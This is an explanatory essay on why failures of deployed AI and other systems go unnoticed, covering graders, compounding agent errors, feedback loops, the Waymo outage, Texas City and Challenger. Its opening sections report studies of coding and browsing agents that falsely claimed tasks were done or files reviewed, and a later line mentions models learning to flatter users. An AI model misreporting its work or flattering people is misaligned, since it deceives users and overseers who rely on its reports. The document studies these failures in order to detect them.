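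A newer grader with better instructions does much better. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, collected 435 reports that programming agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had sent them to the wrong copy of the project. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to find such claims, it caught 60%. When they had it compare each claim with the log of the agent's work, guided by a list of common kinds of misreporting, it caught 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same team wrote the list and labelled the reports, which may make the result look better than it is. The 37% is also not a failure rate, since a report can contain an unsupported claim about work that succeeded.

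*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower test that requires little interpretation. The researchers asked agents built on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files, then checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, although all the files would have fitted in its memory. In 53% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27% it did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

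These rates come from only five scenarios, which Smyth and colleagues made large and complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training may reward answers that look finished, much as user feedback rewarded GPT-4o for flattery.

The rates are higher still when something goes wrong in the agent's environment. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes web tasks that researchers deliberately disrupted. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in at least 99% of runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged HTTP 200 success response, and finished without checking the order's status.

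### Pandey's seven failure modes

A grader that scores answers one at a time also can't detect a problem that exists only across many answers. If a recommendation system shows every user the same few good items, each recommendation may still deserve a pass.

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) lists this as one of seven ways agents fail in production. In the other six, an early mistake passes through later steps that treat it as fact; a tool returns stale or partial data in a valid format; the same request gets different decisions through different channels; a correct decision comes with a wrong explanation; a system under heavy load switches to a simpler method to stay within its time limit; or a system maximises clicks while users lose interest.

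In the paper's best-known result, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five weeks while output diversity fell about 6.5-fold. This result comes from a simulation, though Bajaj cites it as empirical data.

| Week | Kinds of output | Accuracy | Diversity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.200 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.200 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.080 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.080 | 0.973 |
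| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.030 | 0.867 |

Pandey chose the number of kinds of output for each week and held accuracy in that range. Diversity is the number of kinds divided by the number of outputs, which was always 100, so 20 kinds give 0.200 and three give 0.030. The accuracy and diversity results therefore both come from the simulation's settings. They illustrate that accuracy and diversity can move separately, which is true by definition, but not how often this happens. Pandey also presents entropy, a measure of how evenly outputs are spread over the kinds, as an early warning. But entropy was higher in week 4, after 12 of the 20 kinds had disappeared, than in week 1.

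Pandey says the seven types come from systems handling around a billion events a day, but gives no data from them. Several are plausible, and the stale-data case resembles the rebuilt search index, where every component passed its health checks. The seven types are best read as an experienced engineer's list of things to look for. Bajaj cites Pandey, but this adds no independent support because Pandey was the second rater who checked Bajaj's labels.

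### Agreement with people, and what to check instead

Many developers would defend their graders by citing good agreement with human reviewers. In a typical example, *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on hospital paperwork, the grader, GPT 5.4, agreed with 112 of 120 human reviews (93.3%), the same rate at which two reviewers agreed with each other. The reviews covered 60 pieces of work by a single agent. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports similarly close agreement (a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but its grader had notes stating what the agent was supposed to achieve.

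These are good reasons to trust a grader on similar work, particularly when it is given the correct answer, but much weaker reasons to trust it at the boundary, where nobody may have written the notes yet. Average agreement, like average accuracy, can also hide a small group of failures. If the insurer's grader passed all 600 wrong replies about the new policy, its agreement with experts over all 100,000 replies would fall by only 0.6 percentage points.

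A grader's agreement with people also depends on which people rated the work. Narayanan's largest grader had a correlation of 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers who had rated the same summaries. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so their ratings were not just noise. The study does not establish which group was right.

Human spot checks help most when they include answers the grader was sure about. Teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* sent experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of high-confidence ones. Without that sample, people would seldom see an error that the model and the grader both made confidently. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and Luo and Gao had to revise their human reference labels. They found that people and graders working together did best in both settings they report, though these comparisons were observational.

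A program can often check an agent's actions more directly. It can look up whether the refund exists, as the database comparison did in Advani's customer-service tasks, regardless of how confident the agent sounded. The check has to test the result the user asked for. In another case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported that its fix was live and healthy. The service was healthy, but it was still running the old version. The insurer's replies about water damage have no database entry to look up, so somebody who knows the policy has to read them.

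## How an undetected failure spreads

A wrong decision that nobody re-examines can cause further errors. Other software may use it as data, an agent may base its next steps on it, and the model's next version may learn from it. Identical copies of a model can also fail in the same way at the same time.

### Predictions that other systems use as facts

Suppose the insurer's new policy brings in 1,000 claims a month, of which 700 are valid. The model pays 100 of the valid claims and refuses the other 900 claims, including 600 valid ones. A pricing program then reads the payments from the company's database. At $2,000 a claim, it calculates that the policy costs $200,000 a month, when paying every valid claim would cost $1.4 million, and it recommends a lower premium. The lower price attracts more customers, whose claims go to the same model.

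Both programs appear to be working. The claims model's overall accuracy is still 89.5%. The pricing program receives complete records in the right format, and its forecasts closely match later payments because the claims model determines those payments too. The missing cost appears only when enough customers appeal or sue.

The team that runs the claims model may not know that the pricing program uses its output. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls such a program an undeclared consumer and warns that even improving a model can harm the systems that depend on it. If one model overestimates repair costs by 10%, a second model that uses its estimates may learn to divide them by 1.1. Once the overestimate is fixed, the second model's answers become 9% too low. At the insurer, repairing the claims model would raise payments on the new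 policy sevenfold, and the pricing program's forecasts would suddenly look very inaccurate.

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, use the term "data cascades" for problems with data that compound and cause harm downstream. In 2020 they interviewed 53 people building AI for areas such as health, farming and conservation in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45% two or more in a single project. One team forecast where poachers would strike, but most past attacks were missing from its data. Rangers disputed the forecasts, which could have concentrated patrols in some areas and left others open to poachers.

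Some cascades took two or three years to appear. Practitioners had no clear indicator of them and relied on system-wide measures such as accuracy. The 92% figure is a share of people recruited partly through personal networks, not of AI projects. Cascades also include faults that arose before there was any model, such as poorly collected data, so the study is only indirect evidence about predictions that other systems reuse. The rebuilt search index that went unnoticed for 11 days is a more recent example, and a more direct one because a language model wrote its answers from the faulty search results.

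### Small errors over many steps

An agent depends on its own earlier output in much the same way. If each step is right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then

P(all n steps are right) = pⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. A dashboard that charts individual steps would show 99% in both cases. One that relied on the agent's own reports of finished tasks might show no failures.

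*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this calculation around to ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step allows tasks ten times as long. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out that real models don't have constant accuracy over long tasks and may correct their own mistakes.

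The formula underestimates success when agents correct their own errors. If an agent repairs nine out of ten errors before they matter, its effective reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. An error message gives a programming agent the chance to fix its mistake, but an agent that applies the wrong insurance exclusion gets no such message.

An estimate that assumes constant reliability is too optimistic when reliability falls during a task, as OpenAI found it did when Codex had to summarise a conversation repeatedly. An agent that is 99% reliable at each of the first 50 steps and 97% reliable at each of the next 50 finishes only 13% of its tasks.

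Errors can also cluster in certain tasks, as they did in *Humanity's First Exam*. Suppose an agent never errs on 98% of tasks but gets half the steps wrong on the other 2%. Its average reliability per step is still 99%. It completes 98% of its 100-step tasks, compared with the 37% that the formula predicts, but it almost never completes the other 2%. If those are the tasks at the distribution boundary, the formula greatly underestimates the agent's overall success rate and greatly overestimates its success rate at the boundary.

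### Errors passed between agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents, so that one agent's answer becomes part of another's instructions. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) presents a method for tracing errors along such a chain. Each agent receives the original prompt and all the earlier answers. The method scores every answer for made-up content and compares each score with the previous one to show where an error grew. The scores come partly from a language model, so they can miss errors that the model shares with the agents.

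In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage by planting factual errors. They built six kinds of multi-agent system, including chains, debates and voting panels, from three of Alibaba's Qwen models. The systems answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers put the error either in the input shared by all the agents or in one agent's input.

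Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, averaged over the six systems, when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did. The smaller drop is the better measure of how far errors pass between agents, because in the other condition every agent had the error from the start. The other agents seem to have often ignored or corrected a lone mistake, but they were much less able to do so when they had all received the same false information.

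The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy in every system before the researchers planted errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 percentage points when every agent received one. The size of the loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh of interconnected agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a system with rounds of feedback. These starting accuracies are low, and the strongest current models might reject more of the planted errors.

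Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how errors would spread. For each agent, they estimated how strongly a change in its input altered its output, then combined the estimates along the path that messages take. In the simplest case, if three agents in a row each pass on 70% of a change, 34% of it reaches the end. The method's ranking of conditions by how much of the error came through had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a direct comparison of the first input with the final output. But the method was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, so it would be more useful for finding the weakest arrangement than for estimating the damage.

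The agent whose output changes most may not be the one at fault. In another test, the researchers disabled one agent and tried to identify it. Choosing the agent whose output changed most was correct 43% of the time. Subtracting the change that each agent had inherited from earlier ones raised accuracy to 77%. This requires a healthy run of the same task for comparison, which an operator may not have for an unfamiliar case.

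### Retraining on the model's own decisions

A model's errors can pass to its replacement through the training data. Suppose the insurer retrains its claims model every quarter on its own past decisions, corrected only where a customer has won an appeal. Each month, customers win appeals against 60 of the 600 wrong refusals, and the other 540 enter the training data as correct answers. Among these valid claims, the label "refuse" is nine times as common as "pay", so a new model that learns the more common label will keep refusing all claims like them.

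The new model would also do well in testing. If it repeats the old decisions exactly, it matches the records for 940 of the 1,000 claims on the new policy. The dashboard would show 94% accuracy on these claims, although the model is right on only 40% of them, so breaking accuracy down by policy would no longer reveal the problem.

The error may also become part of the drift alarm's baseline. Operators often move the reference window forward when they retrain, so a refusal rate of 90% on the new policy then counts as normal. A corrected model would refuse only 30% of these claims, and that drop could set off the alarm.

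The insurer is worse off than the lender that retrains on the applicants it accepted, because the lender at least learns whether they repaid. The insurer's case also differs from performative prediction, because recording a wrong answer did not change what the correct answer was.

Sculley and colleagues call it a "direct feedback loop" when a model influences its own future training data. They also describe hidden loops, in which separate systems influence each other through the outside world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. Each affects what visitors click, and the clicks become training data for both. Loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, for example because the models update only occasionally.

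Sculley and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, adding some randomization and keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. The insurer could do the latter by training on the sample of claims that its adjusters decide from scratch. Retraining doesn't cause this problem when the model has no influence on the labels, as with DeepMind's hurricane model, because a storm's path doesn't depend on the forecast. Sculley and colleagues argue from experience at Google and don't measure how often feedback loops occur, so the mechanism is much better established than its frequency.

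### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote human assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks out of caution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

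Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the assistants took longer to respond, so some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

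A fallback that normally works can fail this way. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help once every 100 minutes on average, making eight requests a minute in total, and each request takes an assistant one minute. If the cars need help independently of one another, 16 assistants can keep up in more than 99% of minutes.

A blackout then makes every car need help after every 20 minutes of driving. The 800 cars start sending 40 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 16. Since a waiting car sends no new requests, the queue stops growing once only 320 cars are still driving. The other 480 are stopped, waiting an average of 30 minutes each, even though all the cars are following their instructions and the assistants are working at their normal speed.

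These numbers are invented because the real ones are not public. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of assistants to cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. So the hotline, a second fallback meant for cars that were in the way, was overloaded as well.

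Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. The company says that in over 96% of them, the car resumed driving on its own. That percentage counts a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one, and Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. The total also overstates the effect of the dark signals, because it includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the harm done by stranded cars from the harm done by the outage.

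Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. That seems mostly right, since the cars handled most dark signals, and checking with a person is a sensible rule for a small fleet. But the rule was part of how the cars drove, and Waymo changed both the cars and its operations afterwards. It added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

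A response that is safe for one car can also be unsafe for hundreds. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* after the outage, in response to cars that appeared to have stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. Smith argued that the main technical standard for driving automation should set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback state.

In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A system for marking blackouts would not have helped with a flood, although both conditions affected many cars at once.

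### Gray failure

Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble on December 20 began. Waymo said in its filing that it began at about 5 p.m., when requests surged across the fleet. But by then a Waymo had already been in the way of fire engines at the burning substation that caused the outage. The first crew arrived there at 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m. Both accounts can be accurate, because a few badly placed cars would hardly change the total number of requests.

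Engineers call this kind of disagreement a gray failure. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) define the term in *Gray Failure* from their experience with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A system has a gray failure when at least one of its users, either a person or another program, detects that it is unhealthy while its own monitor shows it as healthy.

| | User observes no problem | User observes a problem |
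|---|---|---|
| Monitor observes no problem | Healthy, or a hidden minor fault | Gray failure |
| Monitor observes a problem | Early warning, or a false alarm | Ordinary failure |

In one example, some virtual machines, which are simulated computers that customers rent, had lost most of their network connection. The monitor checked for a regular "heartbeat" signal from each machine, but that signal travelled through the host computer instead of the broken connection. The monitor therefore reported the machines as healthy until a customer complained.

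Gray failures and silent failures overlap, but a gray failure requires a user who observes the problem. If a customer accepts the insurer's wrong refusal without question, neither the customer nor the monitor observes a failure, and the case falls in the table's "healthy" box.

Retries can widen the gap between what the dashboard shows and what users experience. Suppose each attempt to reach a service fails 20% of the time, and the software tries up to three times. If the attempts are independent, all three fail for only 0.8% of requests, so a dashboard of final results shows 99.2% success. Users wait longer, and the service handles 24% more attempts than it would without failures. If that extra load pushes the failure rate of each attempt to 50%, the increase grows to 75%. Dispatchers who called Waymo's busy hotline again may have lengthened its queue in the same way.

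Automatic recovery can do even more damage. Huang and colleagues describe an Azure storage server that was running out of space. A reporting bug hid this from the program that assigned data to servers, so the program kept sending data to it. The server repeatedly crashed, restarted, looked healthy and received more data, until another monitor noticed the crashes and removed it from service. The remaining servers then had to take on its work with less total space. More of them failed in the same way, and the fault eventually spread through the system.

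A wrong answer from a model doesn't usually trigger a retry, because the system counts it as a success. A fallback can add more wrong answers. If the insurer's claims model is overloaded and an older version takes over, it will return decisions on a policy introduced after its training, and the service-health chart will show that the fallback worked.

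## Why organisations do not notice or do not act

An operator may leave a failure unfixed after its users have noticed it, either because nobody measures the outcome that is going wrong or because somebody sees a warning and the organisation sets it aside. A new measurement helps in the first case, but an organisation that has already ignored one warning may well ignore another.

### Who holds which information

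Several parties usually share responsibility for a deployed model. Suppose the insurer bought its claims model from a supplier. The insurer's platform team runs the model, its claims department decides how to use it, and its front-line staff deal with customers.

| Party | Knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | What the training data contained, when the model changed | How the insurer uses the model, which decisions were wrong |
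| Platform team | Inputs, outputs, response times | Policy wording, results of appeals |
| Claims department | New policies, payments, totals of appeals | What the training data lacked |
| Front-line staff | Individual customers with a wrong refusal | How many such customers their colleagues have seen |

Customers win 60 appeals a month against wrong refusals on the new policy. If 30 people handle appeals, each sees about two of these, mixed in with appeals on other policies. The supplier might recognise the problem at once, because it knows the training data contained no such policy, but nobody sends it the appeals.

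Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Rao and colleagues' report for NIST cites research that found a developer doesn't know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use or passes the information on. The deployer may not be free to do so, because activity logs can contain personal data and many companies have promised their business customers privacy. Participants at NIST's workshops asked who was responsible for repairing a fault, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

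Boundaries between teams in the same company cause similar problems. In the focus groups run by Leest and colleagues, data engineers usually checked the stored data, while machine-learning teams watched the predictions. Teams in four of the seven sessions said alarms were hard to interpret when nobody had checked the data upstream. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in another part of the system. Another discovered after a few months that one of its own filters was discarding a quarter of its data.

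Teams in five sessions relied on people elsewhere in the company to notice odd results. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one practitioner said. This can work when those colleagues see the output every day and know whom to call, but the insurer's customers each see only one decision and cannot compare it with anyone else's.

Even a team with all the information may disagree about what it means. In two sessions, data scientists judged a model by whether its predictions matched the true frequency of an event, while business managers judged it by whether it triggered the number of actions they wanted.

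### Cost and incentives

NIST published the report by Rao and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, in March 2026. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Much of it is about why organisations don't monitor even when they know how.

One obvious reason is the significant cost of comprehensive monitoring, which participants said was especially high for agents that work on long tasks and for systems that need people to check their output. One participant said developers have no incentive to build monitoring features if customers won't pay for them. Others blamed competitive pressure and a habit of moving fast even in high-risk fields. Qualified staff are also hard to find, and an organisation without them can develop blind spots and become overconfident. Procedures can also cause delays, and one participant described waiting months for approval of studies that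 were exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

Participants said that companies had little incentive to report incidents to one another and that much of the relevant information was proprietary. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. This probably partly explains why latency and input statistics are popular, since a company can chart them without asking anyone for a correct answer.

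The insurer has a financial incentive not to find its wrong refusals on the new policy, which save it $1.2 million a month, at least until customers sue or leave. A monitor that exposed the errors would cost money to build and then raise the insurer's payments. This incentive can have an effect even if nobody at the company has reasoned this way. A manager has to explain overspending, but may not have to explain underspending caused by wrong refusals.

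The NIST report is a good guide to what experts find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often each obstacle stops anyone. Two of the three workshops were by invitation, and the third was for members of a NIST consortium. The report gives the total attendance as over 250, although the figures it lists for each workshop add up to 216.

### How many hospitals test their models

Hospitals provide some of the few national figures on whether organisations test the models they use. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, as McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, for tasks such as identifying high-risk patients and scheduling appointments. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias.

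Hospitals with more money and those that built their own models were more likely to run such tests. Nong points out that rural and other poorly funded hospitals often buy off-the-shelf models, whose developers may have designed them for very different patients. These hospitals may therefore be the least able to check a model, even though they have the most reason to.

The figures have since improved. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the following for hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024.

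| Check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

The 82% is not directly comparable with Nong's 61%. Chang and colleagues report that 63% of hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy in 2023, a measure probably close to what Nong's team counted. On that basis, the share rose about eight points in a year.

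Another 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" to the question about accuracy, and 18% to the one about monitoring after launch. Hardly any hospitals said they tested none of their models, so most of those outside the 82% didn't know. The survey asked for answers from the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, typically its chief information officer.

Three-quarters of the hospitals said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating their models, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. Shared accountability could equally mean that each body assumes another is checking. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

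*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the same 2024 survey but a slightly different group of hospitals. It reports that a third of the hospitals with predictive models did none of the three checks for most of their models.

All these numbers are based on hospitals' own reports, and only about half responded in 2024, although the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. A "yes" also reveals little about the test, because a hospital that calculated one accuracy figure for all its patients would count as having checked, even if that average hid poor accuracy for one group.

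*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of consultations. Hospitals can't check these notes the way they check risk scores, by waiting to see whether the patient falls ill, so their experience with predictive models may not help much.

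### Alarms that staff learn to ignore

Even when a monitor exists, someone has to take its warnings seriously. Suppose the insurer watches 50 charts, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, which produces about 183 false alarms a year. If four real faults occur and the charts catch 80% of them, only about three alarms are real, so someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98% of the time.

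Alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue, develops because each investigation takes time and nearly always finds nothing, so even a conscientious engineer learns to expect that the next one will find nothing too. Careless staff can make it worse, but they don't cause it.

An alarm is harder to take seriously when nobody remembers what it was for. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, describes engineers who write rules from their own judgement, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. The reasons for such rules often exist only in Slack chats or personal notes. When the engineer who wrote a rule leaves, the next one can't tell whether a 12% change is dangerous or the threshold was a guess. This description comes from earlier interviews and case studies, and the review doesn't estimate how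 common the practice is.

Teams in two of the seven focus groups complained of many false positives. One had reduced them by acting only when several signals moved together. If the insurer sorted its 50 charts into 25 pairs and acted only when both charts in a pair went off on the same day, it would expect about one false alarm a year. It would still catch 64% of the faults, and about three-quarters of its alarms would be real. This assumes that every fault affects both charts in a pair and that the charts err independently. In practice, a holiday moves many charts at once, so the improvement would be smaller.

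### Injury rates at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Operators had overfilled a tower while starting up a unit, and flammable liquid overflowed from a vent stack. The tower's level gauge showed the liquid falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off.

The faulty instruments were only part of the problem. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the accident and asked BP to set up an independent panel, which reviewed safety at BP's five US refineries under James Baker, a former secretary of state. Both the CSB and the panel distinguished personal safety (preventing accidents such as slips and falls) from process safety (keeping dangerous materials under control).

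BP had considerably reduced its personal-injury rates. The company "mistakenly interpreted" this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too, according to the Baker Panel's report, as quoted by Izundu, an editor at the Oil & Gas Journal. Meanwhile, its equipment was deteriorating. ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* lists overdue equipment tests, dangerously thin pipes that the company ignored, and a failure to learn from near misses.

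An injury rate can miss such decay because minor injuries are common and explosions are rare. Suppose a refinery has 15 minor injuries a year and a 2% annual chance of a major explosion. Over several years, better training cuts injuries to 10 a year, while neglected maintenance raises the annual chance of an explosion to 10%. In nine years out of ten there is no explosion, and the only visible change is that injuries have fallen by a third.

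Years without a disaster can also weaken the precautions against one. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) wrote that "people can forget to be afraid" as they lose sight of what their safety systems are for and come to rely on how they did things before.

But people at BP had also documented the danger. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes a 2002 study that warned of a major incident, a 2003 audit that found the plant in poor condition, a key risk for 2005 worded as "Texas City kills someone", and further budget cuts in 2005. The CSB's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, said that BP's executives and directors "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and other information about process safety (Claims Journal, 2007). Texas City therefore seems to have involved both conditions, since the number that got the most attention measured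 the wrong thing and warnings about the danger brought no effective response.

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, had a similar blind spot. The CSB criticised it for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* (2007).

The injury rate can explain only so much. Better indicators would not have paid for the repairs, and budget cuts may have mattered more than any misreading of statistics. BP also had other figures. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the CSB's count of 23 deaths at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion, which should have troubled anyone who thought the refinery's safety record was good.

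A model's overall accuracy, like a refinery's injury rate, is a useful measure that depends almost entirely on common events. But wrong insurance decisions can continue for years without the kind of investigation that a refinery explosion forces. AI operators do have an important advantage over refineries, because they can test their models on rare cases without hurting anyone.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

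The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, but they sealed poorly in the cold.

NASA had known for years that the O-rings were being damaged. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how the damage came to seem acceptable, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance.

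1. Engineers found something that the design did not allow for, such as a ring that hot gas had partly eroded.
2. They formally recorded it as a risk and investigated.
3. They concluded from tests and calculations that the joint would still work, and recorded the risk as acceptable.
4. The next shuttle flew safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis.
5. When a later flight came back with worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted.

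Erosion first appeared on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, when gas removed 0.053 inches from an O-ring. Laboratory tests showed that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches, so engineers believed they had a margin. But the original design had called for no erosion. In 1985, after more serious damage, NASA placed a formal restriction on launches because of the joint, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

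A run of successes is weaker evidence than it feels. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be

0.96²⁴ = 37.5%

Twenty-four successful flights were compatible with a disaster rate of about one in 25. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in an appendix to the official investigation that some NASA managers put the risk at one in 100,000.

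Vaughan argues that managers followed the rules, and that the procedures themselves led them to treat anomalies as acceptable risks. This contradicts the popular view that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which specialisation and hierarchy kept information from people who needed it. Senior managers saw short summaries in which the doubts had mostly disappeared. The insurer's separate departments have a similar problem.

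Critics object that this lets the managers off too lightly. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned of a possible catastrophe in a memo six months earlier, so the damage clearly did not seem normal to everybody. Vaughan would reply that the same engineers had accepted earlier flights with damaged rings, so their objection that night contradicted their own earlier judgements.

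Normalisation of deviance is also an easy idea to overuse. Engineers are often right to conclude from experience that an anomaly is harmless, and at the time the two may look the same. Still, the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found that NASA had come to accept foam striking the spacecraft, much as it had accepted anomalies before the loss of Challenger.

Drift alarms could easily produce the same pattern. If one alarm in 25 signals a serious failure, a team has the same 37.5% chance of seeing 24 harmless ones in a row, after which it may raise the threshold. NASA's engineers recovered the boosters and inspected the rings after nearly every flight, but a team that closes an alarm without checking any of the system's answers learns only that nobody complained. Most AI services can restore an earlier version within hours, however, so misjudging an alarm need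 not be fatal if somebody discovers the mistake in time.

### When people are judged by a metric

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Participants at the NIST workshops named Goodhart's law as a major challenge for monitoring. It can operate in several ways, some of which involve no dishonesty.

Choosing the version with the best score is enough to make the score misleading. Suppose a team builds many versions of a model, and each version's measured score M is its true quality Q plus a random error. If both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of a version with score M is

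E[Q | M] = μ + (M − μ) × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_e²)

Here μ is the average quality, σ_Q is how much true quality varies between versions, and σ_e is the size of the random errors. If σ_Q and σ_e are both one point, a version that scores two points above average is on average only one point better than average. This happens even if the team does nothing wrong, because picking the highest score selects for luck as well as quality.

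A target also changes what people work on. Suppose the insurer's team has time for one improvement. It could raise accuracy by two points on simple claims, which are half the total, or from 40% to 90% on claims under the new policy. The work on simple claims would raise overall accuracy by one point and the work on the new policy by half a point, so a manager who answers for overall accuracy will choose simple claims. This is the right choice if all mistakes are equally harmful, because it corrects 1,000 decisions a month instead of 500. But if a simple claim is worth $300 and a claim under the new policy $2,000, the manager's choice corrects $300,000 worth of decisions a month instead of $1 million.

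Finally, people can improve a number without improving anything else. If the insurer judges its claims department by the number of appeals it loses, a longer appeal form could make half the customers give up. The monthly figure for the new policy would fall from 60 to 30, but the department would still wrongly refuse 600 claims. A site can likewise lower its injury rate by discouraging workers from reporting injuries. The CSB's report criticised the lack of a reporting culture at Texas City and a "check the box" attitude to safety procedures.

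All this can happen in training without any human motive. For example, OpenAI's training led ChatGPT to flatter users because flattery won their approval.

### Complaints in a release meeting

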